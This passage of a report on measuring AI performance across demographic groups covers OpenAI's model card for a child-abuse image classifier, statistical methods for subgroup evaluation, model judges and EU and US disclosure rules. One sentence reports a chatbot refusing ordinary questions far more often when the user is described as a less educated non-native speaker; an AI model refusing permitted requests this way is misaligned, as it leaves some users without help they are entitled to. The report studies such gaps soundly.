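A doctor who reads the recommendation can overrule it, which makes these gaps less dangerous than in an automatic system. But the doctor sees one patient at a time, and when the model doesn't suggest a scan for one poor patient, the omission looks like an ordinary clinical judgment. The pattern appears only when somebody compares many versions of the same case.

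### OpenAI's card for an image classifier

OpenAI (2026) published a model card on 16 November for a classifier that estimates whether an image contains child sexual abuse material. Platforms already recognise known images by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of verified material. They need a classifier to detect images that no one has identified before, which may show a child who is still being abused.

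The card has sections on intended uses, performance by demographic group, tests on real uploads and known limitations. ROOST, which makes open-source safety tools and was a partner in the launch, says in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that it was the first model card for any classifier of this kind. ROOST reports that the card covers both photographs and AI-generated images and gives results by age, race and sex. Performance was weaker for images of the youngest children and for some demographic groups, and OpenAI had not tested the classifier on video.

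The people in those groups are the children in the images, who are not users. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, highlight the results by race for the classifier's main signal. Subtracting each detection rate from 100% gives the false negative rate.

| | Images tagged as Black | Images tagged as other racial groups |
|---|---|---|
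| Abuse images detected | 61.3% | 84.5% to 90.3% |
| Abuse images missed | 38.7% | 9.7% to 15.5% |

The classifier missed abuse images tagged as Black 2.5 to 4 times as often as those tagged as other groups. If the test images resemble real ones, a caveat Rodriguez and colleagues raise, a platform that relied on the classifier would protect Black children much less than other children.

#### Who bears each error

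When the classifier misses an image, it harms the child shown, because the image can keep circulating and investigators may lose a chance to find the child. Flagging a harmless image affects whoever posted it, such as a parent sharing a family photograph, and the reviewer who has to look at it. ROOST says that OpenAI will approve organisations to use the tool only if they can review flagged images and report them to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. A reviewer should therefore see a false alarm before it reaches the authorities, though reviewers can make mistakes too.

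Affected people can have opposing interests. A child needs the classifier to miss as few cases as possible, while an innocent parent needs it to raise few false alarms, and neither of them chose the threshold.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that the card describes the trade-off between recall and precision in substantial detail. Recall is the share of abuse images that the classifier detects, and precision is the share of flagged images that are abuse images. A platform needs to know the precision to decide how many reviewers to hire. Precision isn't the same as the false positive rate, and it can change greatly between a test and a real website.

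Suppose a classifier detects 85% of abuse images and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On a test with 5,000 images of each kind, it flags 4,250 abuse images and five harmless ones, for a precision of 99.9%. On a website where 100 of every million uploads are abuse images, it flags 85 of those and about 1,000 harmless ones, so its precision falls to 7.8% even though its error rates are the same. ROOST says the OpenAI card explains this difference between test sets and real traffic, which should stop at least some platforms from expecting too much.

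OpenAI also compared the classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding about the same number of abuse images, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If 200 of every 1,000 images the existing tool flagged were abuse images, the classifier would flag 520 images, including the same number of abuse images, and false alarms would fall from 800 to 320. That would be a large benefit to innocent users. But the classifier could find the same total number of abuse images while finding fewer of one group of children and more of another, so this comparison can't replace the results by race.

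Early partners' results are harder to compare. Newsroom America reports that reviewers at one partner, fal, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images, and that another partner, invideo AI, said one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The first figure excludes flags in which the classifier was less confident, and a ban may depend on more than the image.

#### What the reviewers praised and found missing

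Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for revealing a racial gap that could attract criticism or even legal liability. They argue that hiding the risk would not remove it, and that safety teams can use the figures to set thresholds and decide when a person should review an image. They also want OpenAI to investigate the cause of the gap and show that it is narrowing.

They would like better performance across age groups, and they object to using US racial categories, which don't measure physical appearance. That distinction matters if uneven performance has a visual cause. *Gender Shades* grouped faces by skin type, while a label such as "Black" covers people with a wide range of skin tones and may not fit children outside the United States. An earlier article, *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026), asked for detection and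 error rates by skin tone, gender, age and region.

No one can tell whether OpenAI's classifier is better or worse than its rivals for Black children, because the rivals have published no cards. François and colleagues count fewer than five commercial classifiers for unknown abuse images. A platform might read about the 38.7%, reject OpenAI's tool and buy one with a larger gap that its maker has never disclosed. Publishing first carries this risk until other developers publish the same figures.

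The reviewers had an interest in seeing model cards succeed. Mitchell was the lead author of the 2019 proposal, and François is the founding president of ROOST. That interest may have made them kinder to OpenAI, but the gap they chose to highlight is the most damaging figure anyone has quoted from the card.

A platform may find it hard to act on that figure. To use a lower threshold for Black children, it would have to estimate the race of everyone in its uploads, which would introduce errors and privacy problems. It could instead lower the threshold for all images and accept more false alarms. OpenAI could do more by improving the classifier, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children helped it train and evaluate on material from past cases. That would require the center to have enough suitable images.

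Publishing weaknesses might help offenders evade detection. François and colleagues reply that offenders find weaknesses anyway, and that platforms should use several safeguards so that one failure doesn't expose a child. This is a persuasive argument for publishing broad results by group, which a safety team can use to plan its reviews, but a less persuasive one for publishing a detailed list of undetected images, which a model card doesn't need.

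Independent evaluators can't simply repeat OpenAI's test, because possessing the images is a crime in most countries. François and colleagues suggest that a trusted body keep a secure collection of verified images and run developers' models on it, returning results by group without releasing any images. ROOST says that OpenAI also uses its card to call for shared, independent testing. Until somebody builds such a service, only the developer and the few organisations with lawful access can produce these results.

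### Choosing which decisions to test

OpenAI published a direct comparison between racial groups for this classifier, but the safety and health chapters of its GPT-6 Astra card included no such comparison. The classifier has one purpose and gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas a language model might help decide who gets a mortgage, a school place or parole. Its developer can't foresee every such decision or how each deployer will word its instructions. On this view, an employer that uses a model to screen applicants should test the screening, and some laws already require employers to commission bias audits.

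Karvonen and Marks's results strengthen the objection, since an employer's own wording could bring back a gap that a developer's test had missed. But they also suggest a way to improve the test. A developer could write 20 realistic prompts for each of four common decisions, such as shortlisting job applicants, choosing tenants, assessing benefit claims and prioritising patients. With the 135 combinations of age, gender and race that Tamkin and colleagues used, that would make 10,800 prompts (4 × 20 × 135), about as many as in the original test. If the gap varied widely between prompts, the developer could publish the range and warn deployers to test their own wording.

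In their 2019 template, Mitchell and colleagues already ask developers to state whether a model is meant to inform decisions about matters such as health or safety, and whether someone could use it that way. They also ask developers to try to identify who might be harmed, how likely the harm is and how serious it would be, and to say so if they considered these questions but could not answer them. Developers can know that employers will use their models to review CVs without having a complete list of future uses.

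A model's developer may answer that its terms forbid automated decisions about people. The model card for the TOXICITY classifier similarly ruled out fully automated moderation and judgments about specific individuals. These warnings help only if deployers follow them. A recruiter who approves the model's ranking in ten seconds may also believe, perhaps correctly, that a human made the decision.

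Tests with altered identities would be inexpensive to run, but they wouldn't measure how often the model wrongly rejects people. Measuring that requires cases with known outcomes, such as past benefit claims that investigators have checked, and the agencies and employers that hold those records are usually deployers. A developer could therefore test for unequal treatment before release, and a benefits agency could then use its own past claims to measure how often the model wrongly rejects or wrongly approves a claim before using it on new ones.

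A rejected tenant is unlikely to read either set of results, especially if the landlord never mentioned the model. The tenant would have to learn which model the landlord used before a model card could help them seek a remedy. A tenants' union, a journalist or a regulator is more likely to link the model to the landlord's rejections, and would need a published result for housing decisions to compare with those rejections.

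## Can differences between groups be measured and interpreted?

Suppose a developer reports that its model correctly answers 90% of health questions from people aged 26 to 64 and 84% of those from people over 65. The model may serve older people worse, but the evaluator may also have tested too few people, put some in the wrong group, or collected harder questions from older people. Even a model that makes the best possible use of its information can produce a real gap. Critics of group reporting could fairly say that a figure with this many possible explanations will confuse more readers than it helps, so it matters how many explanations the evaluator can rule out.

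### Choosing groups and labelling people

*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) sets out the decisions involved in comparing groups, using software that analyses faces as its main example.

An evaluator can divide people by social categories, such as race and gender, or by visible properties, such as skin tone and glasses. Social categories have more influence on people's lives, but they differ between countries and change over time. Visible properties avoid some of these problems, but the evaluator still has to decide, for example, what counts as short hair, and it is hard to say why hair length would matter apart from its connection with gender.

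Someone also has to assign each person to a group. Official documents may conflict with how people describe themselves. Asking people is usually better, but an evaluator who took photographs or text from the web can't ask, and can only guess from a face, a name or a style of writing. These guesses are often wrong, and people may find them insulting.

Wrong guesses about users' groups also make gaps look smaller. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time for group A and 80% for group B, and B makes up a tenth of 1,000 users. An evaluator who guesses each user's group correctly four times in five will label 260 people as B, only 80 of whom are in B. Measured accuracy will be about 87% for the people labelled B and 90% for those labelled A. The measured gap is therefore about three points instead of ten, and testing more users would not correct the error.

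The data can come from four places, and Barocas and colleagues find drawbacks in all of them.

| Source of data | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| An existing dataset | Quick and cheap | Often has few people from small groups, and no labels |
| The web | The evaluator can choose sources with the right mix of people | Hard to get consent or pay anyone |
| Records from the system's own use | Matches the people and conditions the system meets | May have no labels, and outsiders seldom have access |
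| Volunteers | They can consent, describe themselves and receive payment | Slow and expensive |

Collecting data from paid volunteers can still leave people out. Barocas and colleagues cite a project in which many people with disabilities could not record and upload the speech or video that would have helped a system work better for people like them.

Groups may differ in other ways that affect the result. NIST's tests of face recognition found more missed matches for Asian people than for Black or white people, but more time may have passed between the photographs in the Asian pairs. An evaluator can hold such a factor constant, but using only well-lit photographs, for example, would hide the fact that poor light harms face detection more for people with darker skin. Testing across a range of conditions is more informative but needs more data. If everyone with glasses sat in poor light and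 nobody else did, no analysis could separate the effect of the glasses from the effect of the light.

A test can also miss failures that happen at an earlier stage of a system. Software can't identify a face that it failed to detect, so a test that includes only detected faces leaves out some of the people the software serves worst. Refusals could hide failures in a chatbot test in the same way. In the 2024 experiment with user biographies, Claude Opus refused 3.61% of questions with no biography and almost 11% when the biography described a less educated non-native speaker. If a model with those refusal rates got 90% of its answers right in both cases, an evaluator who scored only the answered questions would find no gap. But out of every 1,000 questions, the model would have answered about 868 correctly in the first case and 801 in the second.

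The choice of measure affects how large a gap looks. If a system misses 1% of women and 10% of non-binary people, the gap is nine percentage points or a factor of ten. Readers also tend to treat all accuracy figures in the high nineties as the same, although a fall from 99% to 98% doubles the error rate. Reporting each group's error rate lets readers work out both the difference and the ratio.

These comparisons assume that the evaluator knows the right answers. If investigators have accused one group of benefit fraud more readily than another, their past decisions are an unreliable record of who committed fraud. Barocas and colleagues warn that such errors can make even a careful evaluation meaningless.

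### When collecting the data does harm

A dataset that records race, disability or gender identity can hurt the people in it if it leaks, or if somebody uses it to build a system that targets them. Recruiting more people from disadvantaged groups also means more work for them. Some may not want the evaluation at all, for example because they regard face recognition as a threat and have little reason to help it recognise them.

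*Gender Shades* shared its photographs only with people who had non-commercial purposes, to prevent misuse. As a result, companies that wanted to check their own products had to build a similar set and could not reproduce the test exactly.

Reporting a chatbot's results by ethnicity would not justify the risk of asking every user for their ethnicity. A study with a few hundred paid volunteers avoids most of that risk because the developer never has to attach the labels to anyone's account, but it limits how many people the evaluator can test.

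### How many people a test needs

If a model answers a proportion p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error measures how much that proportion would vary from one random sample to another:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result contains the true value in about 95% of samples. The table gives these intervals for a model that is right 90% of the time. The gap between two groups' scores has a wider interval than either score, because chance affects both.

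| Questions per group | Interval for one group's score | Interval for the gap between two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±8.3 points | ±11.8 points |
| 200 | ±4.2 points | ±5.9 points |
| 1,000 | ±1.9 points | ±2.6 points |

With 50 questions per group, a gap of ten points could easily be chance.

Evaluators can work out in advance how many questions they need. Suppose the true accuracies are 90% and 85%, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance (the test's "power") of finding a difference that is significant at the 5% level. Each group then needs

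(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 680

questions, where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Six age bands, two sexes and five ethnic groups make 60 intersectional groups, which would need about 41,000 questions between them. Detecting a gap half as large would take nearly four times as many.

A developer that can't ask enough questions to find five-point gaps between all groups can still report by group and look for very large ones. By the same formula, distinguishing 90% from 60% takes only about 30 questions per group, or 1,800 for all 60 groups. *Gender Shades* had about 270 darker-skinned women, and Microsoft's error rate for them was 20.8%, give or take about 5 points, which is well above the 0% for lighter-skinned men.

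The same arithmetic can also be used to estimate how many cases a published result was based on. OpenAI's 17-point rise on eating disorders among users under 18 was not statistically significant. If the company scored one reply per case, treated the models' results as independent samples and did not correct for the number of tests, it had at most about 50 cases.

An evaluator needs far less data when asking each question twice, changing only the person's details. If a model answered 6% of questions correctly only for group A and 1% correctly only for group B, again a five-point gap, the evaluator would need about 220 questions, each asked once for each group, to have the same 80% chance of detecting it. This makes tests with altered names or identities attractive, although they leave out differences between real users.

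A shortened safety test may miss differences between groups. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied a statistical method from educational testing to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. For several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen items were enough to estimate a model's total score, which cut the cost by 97% to 99%. But the items that best separate safer models from less safe ones may not be the ones on which a model treats older people worse. Developers could still use the savings to test for differences between groups.

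#### Many recordings of the same people

The formula for the standard error assumes that items are independent, and repeated data from one person breaks that assumption. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed a test of five speech-recognition systems that used 4,282 recordings from only 105 speakers, an average of about 41 each. A system that struggles with someone's accent will probably struggle in most of that person's recordings.

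A common correction divides the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of items per person and r is the correlation between them. With 41 recordings per person and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 9, so the 4,282 recordings would hold about as much information as 480 from separate people.

Accounting for multiple recordings from the same speaker can change the conclusion. When Herlihy and colleagues treated every recording as independent, they found that particular combinations of race and gender had an effect beyond the separate effects of each. When they averaged each speaker's recordings first, they still found the separate effects but no longer found evidence of an additional effect from the combinations.

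### False alarms among many groups

A test at the 5% level will report a significant difference one time in 20 when none exists. An evaluator who makes 20 independent comparisons, with no real gap in any of them, has a chance of at least one false alarm of

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so each of the 20 is tested at the 0.25% level. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, but the number of questions needed to tell 90% from 85% rises from about 680 per group to about 1,300.

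Looking for the worst-scoring group has a similar problem. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time for each of 60 groups, and the evaluator asks 50 questions per group. There is a 77% chance that at least one group will score 80% or lower. A journalist could then use accurate figures to report that the model fails that group twice as often as everyone else, even though the difference is due to chance. The next test would probably pick out a different group.

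Barocas and colleagues separate confirmatory evaluations, which test a hypothesis stated beforehand, from exploratory ones, which look for possible problems. They think most of the famous evaluations were exploratory, because a confirmatory test has to account for everything else that could affect the result. A developer could therefore name a few comparisons in advance, collect enough data to test them properly, and search the rest of its results for unexpected gaps. It would need to test any gap found this way on new data before calling it real.

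### Sharing information between small groups

Small groups are common even in large datasets. Herlihy and colleagues drew a sample of 5,000 patients from US hospital records on diabetes. The sample included 2,689 women, 620 of whom were 80 or older, and six of those 620 were Hispanic. When the researchers divided the patients into 32 groups by age, sex and race, nearly half the groups had fewer than 25 people. Evaluators usually leave such groups out or merge them into an "other" category, which may combine people with little in common.

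Statisticians can instead use what they know about the larger groups to improve their estimates for the small ones. A simple version, called empirical Bayes, pulls each group's score towards the average:

estimate = average + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (group's score − average)

Here σ is the standard error of the group's score and τ is how much the groups' true scores vary. Suppose the average is 90%, true scores typically vary by five points, and a group of 25 people scores 76%. The standard error is about six points, so the fraction is 25 / (25 + 36) = 0.41 and the estimate is 90 − 0.41 × 14, or about 84%. With 1,000 people, the fraction would be 0.97 and the estimate would stay close to 76%, because the estimate depends less on other groups' data when a group has more of its own.

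Herlihy and colleagues used a more flexible regression method. Their equation for the patients had a term for each of the 32 groups, a term for each race, age band and sex, and seven terms for other factors, such as earlier hospital visits. An estimate for Hispanic women over 80 could therefore draw on results for other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80. A penalty shrinks the terms that the data do not support. With no penalty, every group keeps its raw score, and with a very large one, every group gets the same average. The researchers chose a penalty between these extremes by repeatedly fitting the equation to nine tenths of the data and checking it on the rest.

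The researchers could check the method because they had sampled the 5,000 patients from a file of about 74,000 admissions, which they treated as the truth. The regression's estimates were much more accurate than the raw scores, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Empirical Bayes was about as accurate, but the researchers knew of no standard way to calculate intervals for it.

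The method works best when small groups resemble the larger ones they overlap with, and the groups that most need attention may not. *Gender Shades* found that Face++ misclassified 0.7% of darker-skinned men, 6.0% of lighter-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Its error rate for darker-skinned women was 34.5%, far above the 0.7 + 6.0 − 0.8 = 5.9% expected from adding the effects of skin type and sex. The regression can recover a figure like 34.5% from plenty of data, since each group has its own term, but with a dozen darker-skinned women it would have pulled the estimate down towards 5.9%. In the speech data, it also moved the estimates for the groups with the highest and lowest error rates towards the average.

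A developer that uses such estimates should therefore publish each group's raw score and size beside them. Herlihy and colleagues tested the method on only two kinds of data and advise checking it again before using it on other kinds.

In their hospital example, they found no detectable variation in the false negative rate between groups of patients, but the intervals were so wide that they concluded the sample was too small to tell whether the rate differed. "No significant difference" on a model card could mean that the model performs similarly for the groups or that the developer tested too few people to detect a difference.

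### A fair score with unequal errors

Even with unlimited data, a gap can be hard to interpret. A score is calibrated if it matches what happens, so that of all the people with a score of 0.8, 80% turn out to have the outcome. Imagine a calibrated model that predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital. It gives every patient either 0.8 or 0.2, and the hospital offers extra care to anyone who scores at least 0.5. Half of group A score 0.8, but only a fifth of group B do. For 1,000 patients in each group:

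| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.8 and return to hospital | 400 | 160 |
| Score 0.8 and stay well | 100 | 40 |
| Score 0.2 and return to hospital | 100 | 160 |
| Score 0.2 and stay well | 400 | 640 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 100/500 = 20% | 160/320 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/680 = 6% |

A card that gave only accuracy would show no difference between the groups, although the hospital would miss half of the group B patients who needed care and a fifth of those in group A. Reporting only false negative rates would make the model look biased, although a score of 0.8 means the same thing in both groups.

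Pfohl and colleagues show that when groups differ in health or circumstances, error rates usually differ between them, even if the model is the best possible one for each group and the data represent everybody properly. Health and circumstances often differ because of injustice, such as worse housing or less access to doctors, and the model's errors reflect those differences.

Making the error rates equal can be pointless or harmful. In the example, lowering group B's threshold to 0.2 would give extra care to everyone in the group. The hospital could instead match the false negative rates by ignoring three eighths of the high scores in group A, but this would harm patients in group A and help nobody in group B. Better information about group B would help, because the model could then find the 160 patients it now misses among 800 low scores. The gap is still worth publishing, because those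 patients go without extra care whether or not the model is at fault.

#### Controlling for differences between groups

To find out what explains a gap, Pfohl and colleagues propose reweighting the whole population to match the group of interest on some factor, then comparing the model's performance on the two. The false negative rate for both groups together is 32%. If the evaluator weights all 2,000 patients so that only a fifth have high scores, as in group B, the rate rises to 50%. This equals group B's rate, so the mix of scores explains the whole gap.

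The factor an evaluator should control for depends on how the groups differ. If older patients have more illnesses, but the same illnesses carry the same risk at any age, the evaluator should control for the illnesses. If a disease is more common in one group but looks the same in everyone who has it, the evaluator should control for who has the disease. If the same illness produces different symptoms in men and women, neither adjustment will account for the gap. Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on US census data, with models that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 and whether they had public health insurance. Differences in people's characteristics explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups for the income predictions than for the insurance predictions.

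An explained gap can still come from a bad model. Suppose a crude model gave every patient the average risk for their group, 0.5 in A and 0.32 in B. Those scores would be calibrated, but with a threshold of 0.5, the hospital would offer extra care to everyone in group A and nobody in group B. Pfohl and colleagues warn that poorly fitted models can pass these tests, and they recommend using controlled comparisons alongside ordinary results by group.

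Their analysis also assumes that predicting accurately for each group is a fair goal. It probably is for patients who need care, but someone who objects to landlords ranking tenants by predicted income will not be reassured that the predictions are equally accurate for every group.

#### People missing from the data

Statistical adjustment is harder when people are missing from the records. Suppose 200 people in each group have the same symptoms, and 100 in each group have a disease. The records include all 200 people from group A. In group B, half of the people with the disease could not afford the appointment at which a doctor would have diagnosed it, so they are missing from the records. That leaves 50 people with the disease and 100 without it.

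A model that learns from these records and can tell the groups apart will estimate the risk at 50% for group A and 33% for group B. A test on the same records will confirm both figures. If the clinic treats anyone whose estimated risk is above 40%, it will treat everyone with these symptoms in group A and nobody with them in group B, although the true risk is the same in both groups.

Pfohl and colleagues find that the damage depends on how patients came to be included in the data. If inclusion depended only on their group or recorded characteristics, the best model for each group still works in the full population. If it also depended on the outcome, that model may not work, and neither results by group nor controlled comparisons will reveal the failure. Someone has to know how people got into the data, and the clinic's staff are more likely to know than a statistician, but a developer that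 tests on purchased records may have nobody to ask.

### Chatbots and unknown users

Unlike a hospital file, a typical message to a chatbot doesn't include the person's age or sex. There is also often no single right answer, so evaluators have to judge whether a reply was good.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), which recommends ways to design, run and report safety evaluations, defines them as tests of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. The basic question is whether the model did the right thing with a specific input. The definition covers people who ask for something dangerous and people who mean no harm but could be harmed, such as someone asking about the right dose of a drug.

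The right dose depends on facts about the user, such as age and health. If the user's message doesn't include them, an evaluator can check whether the reply asks for them or gives suitable warnings, but not whether the reply was right for that person. To compare groups, evaluators need either inputs that contain the relevant facts or a judge who knows them, as in the study with vulnerability profiles.

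#### Personas and real people

Evaluators often supply the missing facts by inventing a persona, such as a 70-year-old widow with little schooling. This costs little, uses nobody's private data and allows paired comparisons, which need few questions. But it measures how a model responds to a description, which may be a caricature, as some biographies in the 2024 experiment may have been.

Personas can also vary too little, as the simulated patients did in the British study of medical advice. A thousand conversations with ten personas are therefore closer to a test of ten people than of a thousand.

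Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, draws a comparison with laboratory biology. A drug that slows the growth of two lung cancer cell lines may not work on other lung cancers, let alone in a patient. The experiment can be sound, but its result applies only to the conditions the researchers tested. Likewise, a result for three invented widows may not hold beyond those three descriptions.

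A developer could measure how much using personas instead of real people affects its results by paying 200 people over 65 to write the messages they would really send, then comparing the results with those for its personas. If the results were similar, the developer could use personas for most of its testing of later releases.

#### Models as judges

Developers use language models as judges to score replies because people can't read hundreds of thousands of them. A judge's mistakes can hide a gap between groups or create one. For example, a judge might accept 95% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. If a chatbot's true accuracy is 90% in English and 85% in Bengali, its measured accuracy will be 87.5% in English and 83.75% in Bengali, which shrinks the gap from 5 percentage points to 3.75.

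Now suppose the chatbot is 90% accurate in both languages, but the judge accepts only 90% of its good answers in Bengali. The English score is again 87.5%, while the Bengali score falls to 83%. The card would show a 4.5-point gap caused entirely by the scoring, and adding more questions would make the developer more confident that the gap was real.

The remedy is to have people score a sample of replies from each group and compare their scores with the judge's separately for each group. Overall agreement isn't enough, because a judge that is excellent in English but mediocre in Bengali will look good on a mostly English test set. In OpenAI's study of names, the judge agreed with human raters more closely on gender stereotypes than on racial ones.

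Models are still weak judges of some questions. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the team put agreement among human researchers at 77%. Research proposals are unusually hard to judge, so this result doesn't show how well a model would judge health advice, but it is a reason not to assume that a capable model shares the experts' view.

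Human raters disagree too. Baig and colleagues got more consistent verdicts by having researchers discuss disagreements and keeping only verdicts the researchers felt strongly about. Discussion would probably suit raters of health or financial advice. Dropping uncertain cases is riskier when comparing groups, because experts may disagree most about people in unusual circumstances.

### What a card should state

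A line like "over 65s: 84%; ages 26 to 64: 90%" leaves out almost everything a reader needs to judge it. Barocas and colleagues ask evaluators to document their choices and the compromises behind them, and Batalis wants readers to ask what the test measured and which claims that supports. The following entry, for the invented result at the start of this section, would fill about half a page of a system card.

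| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The groups, and who assigned people to them | 400 people aged 26 to 64 and 400 over 65, who gave their own ages |
| Source of the questions | Each volunteer wrote one health question in English |
| Measure | Share of correct answers, with refusals counted as wrong |
| Result | 90% and 84%, a gap of 6 points (95% interval 1 to 11) |
| Smallest gap the test had an 80% chance of detecting | About 7 points |
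| Number of comparisons | One of 12, all chosen before the test |
| Scoring | A model, which agreed with nurses on 94% of a sample of replies to the younger group and 91% of a sample to the older group |
| Other differences between the groups | Older people asked more about medicines, and the gap is 4 points when both groups' questions cover the same subjects |
| People left out | Anyone who doesn't write in English or use the internet |

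When a model makes yes-or-no decisions, the entry should also show how common the outcome is in each group, alongside the error rates and threshold that the 2019 template already includes. Readers could then recognise cases like the hospital's, where the groups had equal accuracy but very different errors.

The rest of the entry gives reasons to be cautious about the two percentages. The gap is significant at the usual 5% level but not after a correction for 12 comparisons, the judge was slightly less reliable for older people, and the choice of subjects may account for a third of the difference. The gap is still a good reason to run a second study, which would have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point gap, if one exists, with about 490 new volunteers in each age group.

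## What the law requires, and whether disclosures are made

Some laws require results by group for narrow products, such as software that ranks job applicants. None of the rules below requires them for the general-purpose models that a company might use to build that software.

| Rule | Who reports | Results by group | Who sees them | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Maker of the system | Yes, with exceptions | Regulators and deployers, some of the public | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
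| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model developer | No | Regulators and companies building on the model | Applies since August 2025 |
| US rule on clinical software (HTI-1) | Maker of certified software | Measures of fairness | Clinicians and other users | Regulator has proposed removal |
| US guidance on AI medical devices | Device maker | Recommended | Regulator and users | Non-binding draft |
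| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employer | Yes, by sex and race | Public | Applies since July 2023 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | No | Public | Applies since January 2026 |

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its heaviest duties for high-risk systems. These include AI in products that safety law already covers, such as medical devices, and AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring, education and policing. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. If a software firm builds a CV-screening tool on one of OpenAI's models, the firm is the provider of the tool and the employer that buys it is the deployer.

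The provider must give deployers instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13*, the official text as amended in July 2026, lists what these must contain, including the intended purpose, the expected accuracy and anything foreseeable that might reduce it. "When appropriate", the instructions must also give the system's "performance regarding specific persons or groups of persons" on whom it is meant to be used, who for a screening tool are the applicants.

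The provider also has to write technical documentation for regulators. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires this documentation to include overall accuracy, "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons", measures of "potentially discriminatory impacts", and signed and dated test reports. The item on groups is not qualified by "when appropriate", although the whole annex applies only "as applicable to the relevant AI system". A provider that decided not to tell deployers about a gap in accuracy between groups would probably still have to show it to a regulator.

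The Act does not list the groups or set a minimum number of people to test. A provider could compare men with women, find no difference and never compare age groups.

Neither document has to appear on the provider's website. But the Act as adopted in 2024 sets up a public database in which providers register most systems for sensitive purposes and, except in policing and migration, upload their instructions for use. Employers must also tell applicants when a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. An applicant who found out the tool's name could then look up its group results, if the provider had judged it appropriate to include them.

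### General-purpose models in Europe and California

Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. They must write one document for the AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises them, and another for companies that build on their models. The European Commission's *Annex XII*, which covers the second document, begins with the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into and the developer's acceptable use rules. Prighter's *Annex XI* reproduces a similar list for the AI Office, to be filled in "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". Developers of the most capable models must add evaluation results, but *Annex XI* doesn't mention results by group.

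The European Commission (2025) published the transparency chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025. The chapter turns these lists into a form with spaces for intended uses and any methods of detecting bias in the training data, but no space for how well the finished model works for different people. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers provide their technical documentation to the AI Office on request. The code encourages them to consider publishing the information but does not require them to.

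The maker of a hiring tool therefore has to report accuracy by group, but the developer of the underlying model doesn't have to supply any group results. The European Commission's *Recital 101* says that companies building on a model need "a good understanding of the models and their capabilities" to integrate it and meet their own legal duties. That understanding would seem to include knowing that a model is weak in Bengali, but the annexes don't require the developer to disclose this.

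This arrangement resembles the proposal to leave context to deployers, but it makes testing easier to fund. The maker of a screening tool may sell it to hundreds of employers and can spread the cost of testing across them, which a single dental practice could not do. But an employer that turned an ordinary chatbot into a screening tool might count as the provider, and would then have to do all the testing alone.

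California's SB 53 requires AI developers to publish information about their models, but not evaluation results by group. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report with each new model, stating its intended uses and the languages it supports. A developer may have to state that its model supports Bengali, for example, but not how often it is wrong in Bengali. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, such as the risk that a model will help someone kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident.

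### Why Europe postponed its high-risk rules

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with sensitive purposes, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

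One reason was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act, so companies wanted to see the standards before the duties began. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the others.

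Supporters of the Omnibus also argued that it would simplify the rules and protect European competitiveness. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, agrees that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding but calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the EU gave companies more time to meet requirements that it should have reduced.

The Omnibus may make results by group easier to produce. EU privacy law restricts records of ethnicity and disability, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. Providers will now find it harder to cite privacy law as the reason for not comparing groups.

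### Clinical software and medical devices in the United States

The US health department came closer than any other regulator covered here to making the 2019 model card a legal requirement. ONC, its office for health technology, certifies electronic health-record software. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors use certified software, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*.

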